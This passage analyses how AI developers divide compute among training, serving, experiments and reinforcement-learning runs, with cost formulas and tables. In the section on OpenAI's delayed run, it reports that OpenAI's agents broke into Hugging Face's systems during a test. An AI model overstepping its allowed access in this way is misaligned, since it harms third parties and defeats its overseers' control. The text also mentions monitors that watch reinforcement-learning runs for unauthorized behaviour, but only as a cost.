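| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
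| Searching ahead through possible moves, as game-playing programs do | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Removing parameters after training | About 1 | About 1 | 50% |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is cheap | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These percentages use the average exchange rate over each method's whole range, but the formula uses the rate at the developer's current position. They still suggest that neither activity should dominate. OpenAI's 2025 split and Anthropic's shares since 2025 are within or close to the range of these percentages.

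That agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because small departures from the cheapest mix add little to the total cost. With a one-to-one exchange rate, a developer that spends 66% on training and 34% on inference pays only about 6% more than necessary, and one that spends 73% and 27% pays 13% more. A company has little reason to correct such errors, and nobody knows the exchange rate precisely enough to detect them. But Z.ai's split of 95% to 5% would more than double the cost.

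A larger customer base should also lead to a larger training run. If the number of requests quadruples and training compute trades one to one against compute per request, the cheapest response is to double spending on training and halve the compute for each request. Spending on serving then doubles too, so the training run's share of spending would stay the same.

### What the argument leaves out

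Erdil uses "training" to mean the work of making a particular model, but companies publish totals for all their R&D. Comparing serving costs with one rather than the other can reverse the result. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Serving customers will cost it $4.8 billion or more in 2026 if the second half of the year costs at least as much as the first, so serving would roughly equal the previous year's R&D compute. OpenAI, by contrast, spent up to $8 billion on inference in 2025, about 17 times the $480 million it spent on final training runs in 2024.

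Taken literally, the formula suggests that OpenAI should have spent about $2 billion on those final runs, which would have reduced the inference bill to $2 billion. There are two good reasons why it might not have. Research also improves models, so some of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on experiments and unreleased models may have been a substitute for larger runs. And once a developer has made its model as small as it can without losing quality, more training no longer makes serving cheaper, so inference can grow to any share of the total. Erdil considers this limit the most plausible way for his conclusion to fail.

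Developers also have to train a model before they know how many people will use it, while Erdil's calculation assumes that they can predict demand. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast in early 2026 that the company would "go bankrupt" if demand grew fivefold a year instead of the tenfold he had planned for, as Hindustan Times reported. That risk is also a reason not to put everything into training. The $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving in the first half of 2026 brought in $16.3 billion, enough to cover its whole compute bill. A year earlier, revenue had covered only half of the bill.

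A shortage of chips doesn't change the cheapest ratio if the developer must answer a fixed number of requests. The ratio changes if the developer can turn customers away, as Anthropic did, because it can then keep more chips for research than the formula implies, though it loses sales. A developer that is waiting for new chips may do the opposite and use less compute for training, even if serving the model then takes more. OpenAI's fleet, for example, quadrupled in 2025, so compute was much scarcer when it trained a model than when it served that model a year later.

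The cost of serving at a given quality also falls after the model is finished. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference is a lasting burden because developers pay for it with every use, while they can spread the cost of training over many users. Epoch AI replied that this may be overstated, since the price of any given level of capability falls rapidly. If inference will soon be cheap anyway, developers gain less from extra training that reduces its cost.

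Competition pushes the other way, toward more spending on R&D. The formula holds quality constant, but a developer whose model is only as good as last year's will lose customers to its rivals. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will fall behind unless it can use its models to speed up the development of new ones. A company that believes this has reason to spend far more on R&D than would minimize the cost of serving its current customers.

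The developer of an open model pays to train it, but other companies pay for most of the inference. Z.ai publishes the parameters of its leading models, so anyone with suitable chips can run them at their own expense. Its 5% figure covers only the service that Z.ai provides directly. Inference across all users could cost as much as Z.ai spent on training or many times more, but Z.ai has less reason to reduce that total because others pay most of it.

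## Why do experiments and smaller runs use more compute than the final run?

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D, not counting the compute used to serve customers, and less than a tenth of it went to final training runs. A final run follows a recipe, which includes the model's design, its training text and settings such as how fast the parameters change. The developer chooses this recipe by training other models first. Most of these cost far less than the final run, but there are many of them.

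### What happens before a final run

Researchers test most ideas on a small model first. They change one thing, such as how the model's layers connect or how much computer code its training text contains, and compare the result with an unchanged model of the same size. They use this comparison only to decide whether to run a larger test, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in one a thousand times larger.

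For the ideas that pass, the developer trains a series of models with the same recipe at increasing sizes. As training compute grows, the error in a model's predictions usually falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. The developer fits this curve to the small models' errors and extends it to predict the error at full size. This helps the developer choose the final run's recipe, number of parameters and amount of training text.

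In a simple scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor:

removable error = *a* × compute^(−*b*)

The developer estimates *a* and *b* for each recipe. The table gives an invented comparison.

| Compute, relative to the final run | Error with recipe A | Error with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 10% (measured) | 0.430 | 0.428 |
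| 100% (predicted) | 0.370 | 0.359 |

A developer that tested only at 1% would choose recipe A, and would then need 56% more compute to match B's result. On a run that cost $400 million, like GPT-4.5's, that is an extra $224 million. The four tests would cost $88 million. But small errors in the tests can greatly change the predicted lead. If the 10% run made B look 0.005 better than it is, B's real lead at full size would be 0.002 instead of 0.011. Developers can guard against this by repeating runs or adding more sizes, which makes the ladder more expensive.

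Some problems, such as network failures or sudden jumps in the training error, appear only when thousands of chips work together. Developers therefore use trial runs near full scale to test whether the software, the cluster and the settings are ready. A ten-day trial on the whole cluster uses a tenth as much compute as a 100-day final run, but it occupies the same share of the developer's chips while it runs.

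Developers also use existing models to write, rewrite or grade training text for the final run. Suppose a tenth of that text is generated, and the developer keeps one generated sample in four. The developer must then generate 40% as many tokens as the final run will train on. With a model of the same size, this takes 13% as much arithmetic as the final run, because generating a token takes a third as much as training on it. If chip utilization during generation is a quarter of what it is during training, generation takes 53% as many chip-hours as the final run.

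A developer may also train a full-size model and decide not to release it, as Meta did with Behemoth. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three internal models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The article summarizes an investigation by METR, a research organization that assesses AI risks. Anthropic's employees use its internal models in their work, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily a failure. If Anthropic later releases one of the three, its run will count as a final training run, which will raise final runs' share of R&D compute without changing the amount of compute used.

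### A ladder that costs more than the final run

Suppose a developer has 36 candidate recipes. It tests each one at 1% of the final run's compute, then the best 12 at 3% each and the best four at 10% each. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a 1% run could train a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the text.

| Compute per run, relative to the final run | Number of runs | Total compute, relative to the final run |
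|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 36% |
| 3% | 12 | 36% |
| 10% | 4 | 40% |
| All experiments | 52 | 112% |

The experiments at each size use about the same total compute because the developer keeps a third of the recipes at each step while the compute per run roughly triples. If it kept half of them each time, it would need 18 runs at 3% and nine at 10%, and the total would rise to 180% of the final run's compute. Lower utilization also increases the chip-hours needed. At half the final run's utilization, the original 52 experiments would take 224% of the final run's chip-hours.

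The 112% comes to about $450 million for a run that cost as much as GPT-4.5's. In 2024, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, enough for ten such ladders, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it spent the money this way.

The final run can use more compute than the experiments before it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes how it builds its OLMo models, reported in 2025 that developing a series of them emitted about half as much carbon as the final training runs. The final runs therefore produced about two-thirds of the total emissions. These models were small compared with those of the leading developers, and emissions are only a rough measure of compute.

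How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the final run. Suppose that doubling the compute for exploration makes the final run 2^*β* times as efficient. A developer with a fixed R&D budget then gets the best final model when:

final run's share of R&D compute = 1 ÷ (1 + *β*)

If doubling exploration doubles the final run's efficiency, *β* is 1 and an even split between exploration and the final run is best. For OpenAI's 9.6% to be the best share for the final run, *β* would have to be about 9.4, meaning that doubling exploration would make the run almost 700 times as efficient, which isn't believable. More likely, the experiments also improved later models and smaller products, and some of the compute went to unreleased models. A developer may also keep its final run small because a larger model would cost more to serve.

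### Do followers need less exploration?

Denain and Wu argue that companies at the frontier have to explore more because they must find out for themselves which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps it narrow its search.

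If a leading developer needs ten of the ladders above, its experiments and final run together use 12.2 times the compute of the final run alone. A follower that already knows which ideas worked might need only one ladder, for a total of 2.12 times the compute of its final run. If both final runs were the same size, the follower would use about a sixth as much compute as the leader, and its final run would take 47% of its R&D compute instead of 8%.

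The OLMo figure and MiniMax's share fit this argument, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Both Chinese companies show signs of having learned from Claude's outputs. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than its Chinese competitors DeepSeek and Moonshot. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give the GLM-5 finding little weight because the model could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

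Even precise shares for many more developers might not show whether followers are copying the leaders, because followers usually have less compute as well. Anthropic's yearly compute spending was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A model has to reach a certain size to be useful, so a poorer developer may have to spend a larger part of its budget on the final run even if it learns nothing from the leaders. But a shortage of compute is also a reason to look for more efficient methods, which takes experiments, so a developer that does copy could still spend a small share on its final run.

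Copying published methods may also be getting easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. This saves researchers' time, though rerunning an experiment still takes compute.

### AI agents that do research

Leading developers now use AI agents for much of their research. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee it and where the compute goes. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's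 most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents work. It reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that until June 2026, agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. For 1,000 researchers, that equals about 1,000 agents running around the clock. Anthropic's 30,000 agents suggest much heavier use, unless many of them were waiting. Most probably weren't, since Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month, which would be one every 80 seconds per agent if they all came from that platform.

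The compute cost of this work is largely unknown. Agents use compute for their own inference and for the experiments they start, and OpenAI doesn't give a total for either. It does say that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference per day at the prices it charges customers, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Two-fifths of researchers are between those two points and a tenth are above the higher one, so the average must be at least:

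0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 per day

Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $235 million per year for every 1,000 researchers, or about 0.5% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The average could be several times higher if the heaviest users spend far more than $7,000. But the inference costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

A research project at Anthropic suggests a higher total. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost $16 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a quarter, which is 15% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. But many agents may do cheaper work, and the $18,000 may include the experiments as well as the agents'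 inference.

Anthropic's figures on safety research suggest that research carried out by AI used at most half of the compute for AI research in a sample week in July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research that week, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the total includes the AI's research, a share above half would have put the AI's safety work alone above 6% of the total.

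OpenAI's earlier plans imply a larger cost than its usage figures do. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* describes a plan to run an automated research intern on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Renting 200,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $3.5 billion. OpenAI now says it has reached the research-intern goal, but it hasn't said how many chips the intern uses.

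The experiments could easily cost more than the agents' own inference. A single test at 1% of GPT-4.5's compute would cost $4 million, as much as a year of agent inference for 17 researchers at the $940 minimum. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company found that the increase correlated with agent use, but its compute supply had also grown, so the agents may not have caused it. Agents can also save compute by finding bugs and fixing failed jobs sooner.

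METR's investigation gives some reason to think this research is a good use of chips. Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

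Better records could show how much compute the agents use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log the chip-hours of every job and, for R&D jobs, which agent started it. An auditor could then separate the experiments that agents start from those that people start. The published totals would be less informative because the proposal groups coding agents with evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts.

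### If small runs became better predictors

More accurate predictions from small runs would let developers use less compute for exploration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the example of the leader with ten ladders, if the developer could rely on its 3% runs, it could skip the 10% runs. Each ladder would then use 72% as much compute as the final run instead of 112%. With the same R&D budget, the developer could make its final run 49% larger, and the run's share of R&D compute would rise from 8% to 12%. If the 1% runs were enough, the final run could be 2.7 times its original size and use 22% of R&D compute.

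Scaling laws fitted to small runs predict a model's average error on text better than they predict particular skills, such as finding a bug in a program. Small runs also can't show whether a cluster's network will work reliably in a large one.

The developer might not give the freed compute to the final run, either. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. The restrictions limited how much of it could go back to Astra, so this doesn't show what OpenAI would do without them, but its researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

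Agents could also use up the compute saved by better predictions. If the developer dropped the 10% runs but its agents proposed 72 recipes instead of 36, it would run 72 tests at 1% and 24 at 3%. Each ladder would then use 144% as much compute as the final run, more than before the predictions improved.

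## Do reinforcement-learning rollouts enlarge the biggest run or compete with it?

Reinforcement-learning rollouts enlarge the biggest run if an analyst counts reinforcement learning as part of it. If the analyst counts reinforcement learning as separate work on a finished base model, the biggest run is smaller and the rollouts compete with it for chips. The choice hardly mattered while reinforcement learning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but at a developer that spends equally on the two, including reinforcement learning doubles the size of the biggest run.

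### How the loop works

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides reinforcement-learning work among a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator is a group of chips that run the current model on a set of problems and produce several attempts at each. The environment scores the attempts, for example by running a program the model has written against a set of tests. The trainer, another group of chips, adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. It then sends the new parameters to the generator, and the loop starts again.

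Most developers of open models use some version of GRPO, a method that compares each attempt at a problem with the others. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, and four attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the four attempts that scored above it more likely and the 12 that scored below it less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, although they cost just as much to generate. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model passed all its attempts on an average of 55% of the problems.

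### Where the chip time goes

Generation can be the smaller part of the arithmetic. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the trainer uses every token once.

Developers generate more attempts than they train on. Because some attempts take much longer than others, Chen and colleagues started more than they needed and stopped once enough had finished. In a run with the open model Qwen3-235B, they discarded 60% of the attempts. If the discarded attempts were as long as the rest, generation took about 45% of the run's computing operations.

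Generation's share of the chips was much higher. The run used 192 chips, three-quarters of the total, to generate rollouts and 64 to update the model. Even then, the updating chips spent 30% of their time waiting for rollouts, and their utilization was only 10.5%. Generation was also the bottleneck in the other three experiments.

| Experiment | Chips generating rollouts | Chips updating the model | Time the updating chips waited |
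|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B with long reasoning | 192 | 64 | 30% |
| GLM-5 with frequent tool use | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B with many simultaneous attempts | 24 | 32, later 48 | 30% to 60% |
| Qwen3-235B with slow attempts saved and resumed | 64 | 32 | 60% |

Producing one token at a time keeps utilization low, and the generator loses more time whenever a model uses tools, because it has to wait for a program to run. In the GLM-5 experiment, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51 as training progressed. These experiments used open-source software and at most 256 chips, and the largest developers may well waste less.

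Monitoring a reinforcement-learning run adds to its cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that watch for unauthorized behavior during reinforcement learning with tools. The company estimates that these systems use about 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, though this varies a lot between tasks. If generation takes three-quarters of a run's chip time, monitoring adds about 15% to the cost of the run.

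### Rollouts on scattered chips

In pre-training, the chips must combine their results every few seconds, so developers connect them with a very fast network. In reinforcement learning, only the chips doing the training need such a network. The 192 generating chips in the Qwen3 run worked as 24 groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model. Each group receives problems and new parameters and sends back text.

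The amount of data is small enough to send between data centers. At the measured 1.95 rollouts per second, the generator needed 4.4 minutes to produce the 512 rollouts for one update. The parameters took up about 235 gigabytes, so sending a new copy to another site after every update would require a connection of about 7 gigabits per second. The rollouts contained at most 17 million tokens, well under a gigabyte.

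The generator doesn't have to stop and wait for each new copy, either. With PipelineRL, the trainer sends new parameters while attempts are still in progress, so the generator may start an answer with one version of the model and finish it with another. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that PipelineRL needed less compute than a common alternative to reach about the same final performance, because the chips were idle less. Training becomes unstable if the generator's parameters are too old. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the generator. Chen and colleagues allowed 16 updates, a lag of about 70 minutes in the Qwen3 run.

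A developer could therefore generate rollouts on older chips, or on chips that serve customers at busier hours, and use its best cluster to pre-train the next model. The largest run could then use more chips than the largest cluster has, and an analyst who counted only the chips at one site would underestimate the run's size.

Rollouts face practical obstacles. Each attempt at a programming task needs its own isolated environment, called a sandbox. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 attempts at once, they exceeded their account limits with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Security requirements can also rule out spare chips. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring its strictest isolation for all work with its Astra models, and many jobs had to wait until it moved them to suitable systems.

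### One run or two?

Grok 4 shows how much the accounting matters. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says the company used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", but gives no exact ratio of reinforcement-learning to pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimated that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The table assumes that Grok 4 used the same pre-training as Grok 3, and that its reinforcement learning took as many chip-hours as that pre-training.

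| | Reinforcement learning is part of the run | Reinforcement learning is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 123 million chip-hours | 123 million chip-hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 123 million chip-hours in the same run | 123 million chip-hours in another run |
| Largest run | 246 million chip-hours, $490 million | 123 million chip-hours, $245 million |
| Share of xAI's compute spending in 2025 | 10% to 12% | 5% to 6% |

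The choice of convention may not change the fleet share. If both stages used 100,000 chips, the run took 42% of xAI's fleet either way, but it lasted 103 days if the stages count as one run and 51 if they count separately.

If a model has one pre-training stage and one reinforcement-learning stage, counting them as a single run at most doubles the size of the largest run, because the larger stage is always at least half of the total. The size doubles when the stages are equal and grows by only 1% when one stage is 100 times the size of the other.

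The assumption of equal chip-hours is only one reading of xAI's statement. If "at pretraining scale" referred to FLOP, and utilization in reinforcement learning was a quarter of that in pre-training, reinforcement learning took four-fifths of the chip-hours. Counted separately, it would be the largest run, at about $390 million. (A factor of four is about midway between the factors implied by the two sets of utilization ranges that Denain and Wu give.)

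Epoch AI treats reinforcement learning as part of the final run. Under the rules for its database of models, given in *Estimation*, a model's total also includes the pre-training of any base model it was built on. These totals work for comparing the sizes of models, but adding them together counts a shared base model more than once. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In the example, Grok 3 would then have taken 135 million chip-hours. Adding this to Grok 4's 246 million gives 381 million, but xAI would have used only 258 million. Denain and Wu avoid this overcount by including a shared base model only once.

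An analyst who counted the updates as training but the rollouts as inference would calculate a much smaller size for the run. In the Qwen3 experiment, this would exclude three-quarters of the chips. Text that one model writes to train another is harder to classify. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data, but doesn't settle the question.

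### Published ratios

Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI. The essay *How well does RL scale* estimates that using reinforcement learning to train the first models to reason at length added only about 1% to the compute used to train their base models.

Better figures exist for a few models. Khatri and colleagues report the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of its R1 model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects estimates for R1, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

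| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate) | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Less than 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (estimate) | Less than 0.01% |
| Grok 4 | No figure disclosed | "At pretraining scale" |

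The two DeepSeek figures, 3.75% and 20%, are hard to reconcile. Even at peak speed, 100,000 H800-hours provide only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and real utilization is far lower. R1 would have needed several times as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero to reach the 20% estimate. The 3.75% figure is safer because it is based on hours that DeepSeek disclosed, while the 20% figure depends on a guess that the company generated about two trillion tokens.

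The ratio is easier to check for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.1 405B. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 30 million H100-hours, and Ultra's reinforcement learning took about 0.5% as many. Microsoft's reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning generated only about 460 million tokens. It updated the model 90 times, and each update used eight attempts at each of 64 problems, with about 10,000 tokens per attempt.

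These two ratios are weak evidence about the leading developers. Before applying reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained its model on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore benefited from reinforcement learning that other companies had paid for.

The published figures on reinforcement learning at the frontier mostly describe growth. OpenAI showed that o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI concluded that this almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning alone. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that all developers were still spending little on this stage but were working to increase that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions". R&D World reported that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed at Grok 4's launch that the company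 had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as any rival. But xAI's rivals hadn't published their figures, so it couldn't know how much they had used.

Tenfold growth in reinforcement learning has little effect on the size of the largest run at first. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute, raising reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10 enlarges the run by 9%. Raising it from 10 to 100 enlarges the run by 82%, and going from 100 to 1,000 would make the run 5.5 times as large. By then, reinforcement learning is most of the run and can't keep growing faster than the run itself. Epoch AI predicted that growth in reinforcement learning would slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold per year.

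### How much reinforcement learning is worthwhile

Khatri and colleagues studied what a developer gets for more compute on reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve math problems. They found that its score on new problems of the same kind followed an S-shaped curve:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*_mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

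Here *R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far and *C*_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for the paper's best recipe in one comparison. With *B* = 2, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times *C*_mid. Tripling the compute again raises this only to 99%.

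To check the curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. This run, the study's largest, used less than a quarter of the total compute, so the experiments needed to find a good recipe used more than three times as much. A single study can't show what large developers spend, but this one suggests that reinforcement learning also needs a lot of experimentation.

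A developer can raise the performance ceiling of reinforcement learning by letting the model reason at greater length or by starting with a better model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that only adds rollouts will eventually gain little, and a larger pre-training run may then be a better use of its chips. Epoch AI also warned that developers could run short of suitable training problems.

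Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They used chess because a computer can check every move and small models can learn to play. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train some of them to solve puzzles. In all, they tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

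It was best to use almost all of a small budget for pre-training, because a weak model learned little from its attempts. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to all the results. At the budget where each model size becomes the best choice, the formula gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

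These are shares of FLOP, and Shen and colleagues note that the same number of FLOP can take different amounts of time. If utilization in reinforcement learning is a quarter of that in pre-training, reinforcement learning with 20% of the FLOP takes half the chip-hours, and with 28% it takes 61%. At the 28% share, a developer would spend more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, even though pre-training used most of the FLOP.

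The result may not apply to the largest models, because the biggest budget in the calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/40,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The result also depends on how one measures success. Reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a puzzle on its first attempt, but often did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. More pre-training was often the better way to raise that chance.

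### OpenAI's delayed run

By 2026, OpenAI was planning individual reinforcement learning (RL) runs as large projects. In July, during a test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold while it did smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted "the large frontier RL run" on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

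There may have been more than one such run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase in the plural, and *Path to Astra* says the company held back "certain larger" runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after the restart, so the delayed work was probably for a later model.

OpenAI hasn't said how many chips the run needs, how long it will last or what it will cost. "Largest" here means the largest of the company's reinforcement learning runs, so the run could still be smaller than a pre-training run. The delay is evidence that OpenAI schedules this work separately, but it doesn't show how much of the company's compute the run will use.

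OpenAI said that Astra, the released model, came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast as an H100, 100,000 of them would have 14% of the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. That figure excludes any rollouts OpenAI generated elsewhere.

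If the next version of Astra uses the same pre-training, Epoch AI's convention will count that pre-training and all the reinforcement learning since as part of its final run. Suppose Astra took 100 units of pre-training and 50 of reinforcement learning, and the next version adds 150 more of reinforcement learning. The largest run then doubles from 150 units to 300 without any new pre-training. But if OpenAI uses the 150 new units in 2027, only those count toward the run's share of that year's spending. Dividing the cost of all 300 by 2027 spending would make the share twice as large as it should be.

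## When does it pay to put compute into one giant run?

A developer should keep enlarging its biggest run as long as the next dollar earns more there than it would if spent on serving customers, running experiments or training another model. Each extra dollar improves the model less than the one before, so at some size another use becomes more profitable. In 2025, OpenAI apparently decided that a smaller run was better for GPT-5. A year later, it trained GPT-6 Astra in what it calls its largest run so far.

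### The value of the next dollar

In the hypothetical comparison of two recipes, ten times as much compute cut the removable part of recipe A's error by 14%. The table applies the same rule to runs of different cost.

| Cost of the run | Removable error | Reduction from another $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.500 | 0.0031 |
| $1 billion | 0.430 | 0.00028 |
| $10 billion | 0.370 | 0.000024 |

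Another $10 million does almost 130 times as much for the smallest run as for the largest.

To compare this with other uses of the money, a developer has to convert lower error into profit. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, *k*, to what the model earns over its life after serving costs. The last dollar spent on a run of cost *C* then earns 0.43 × *k* ÷ *C*, where 0.43 is one divided by the natural logarithm of 10. If a dollar would earn *r* in its best other use, the run should grow until the two are equal:

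best cost of the run = 0.43 × *k* ÷ *r*

If *k* is $10 billion and a dollar would earn $2 elsewhere, the best run costs about $2.2 billion. That falls to about $870 million if a dollar would earn $5 elsewhere.

Serving customers can earn that much. The chip analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. That is $3.30 to $5 of revenue for every dollar spent on capacity. But these are averages, and an additional megawatt earns little if customers don't need it.

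Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers, and earns $150 billion from the serving. Raising training spending to $70 billion would make the model only 1.4 times as large, which would cut the removable error by 2.2% under the 14% rule. The same $20 billion spent on serving would bring in $60 billion at the average rate in his example. Amodei concluded that a developer should spend neither 5% nor 95% of its compute on training. By training he meant all R&D, so his example doesn't show how much of the R&D compute should go to one run.

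Experiments use chips that could go to the largest run, but they become more valuable as that run grows. A discovery that makes training 10% more efficient saves about $40 million on a $400 million run and $400 million on a $4 billion run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a large run, according to Transformer. xAI may not have been sure of its algorithms when it trained Grok 4. It pre-trained the model on more data than any other at the time, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

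Assuming a constant *k* may undervalue large runs for customers with long tasks. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake. Cutting its mistake rate by 14% roughly doubles that chance, to 1.3%. A small improvement could therefore make a model useful for work that customers couldn't give it before. These figures are only an illustration, because errors in predicting text aren't the same as mistakes in a task.

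### More users for the same run

A developer pays for a training run once, while serving costs grow with every request. A $1 billion run costs $1 per user when spread over ChatGPT's billion weekly users, but would cost $100 per user for a company with 10 million. If every user gains the same from a better model, a developer with ten times as many users has ten times the *k* and should make its largest run ten times as large.

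Past profits are a poor guide to whether the next, larger run will pay. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion, or $3 billion after serving costs. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model. To recover the extra $9 billion, the new model has to earn at least $12 billion after serving costs. A fast-growing market could make that possible, though better quality alone may not.

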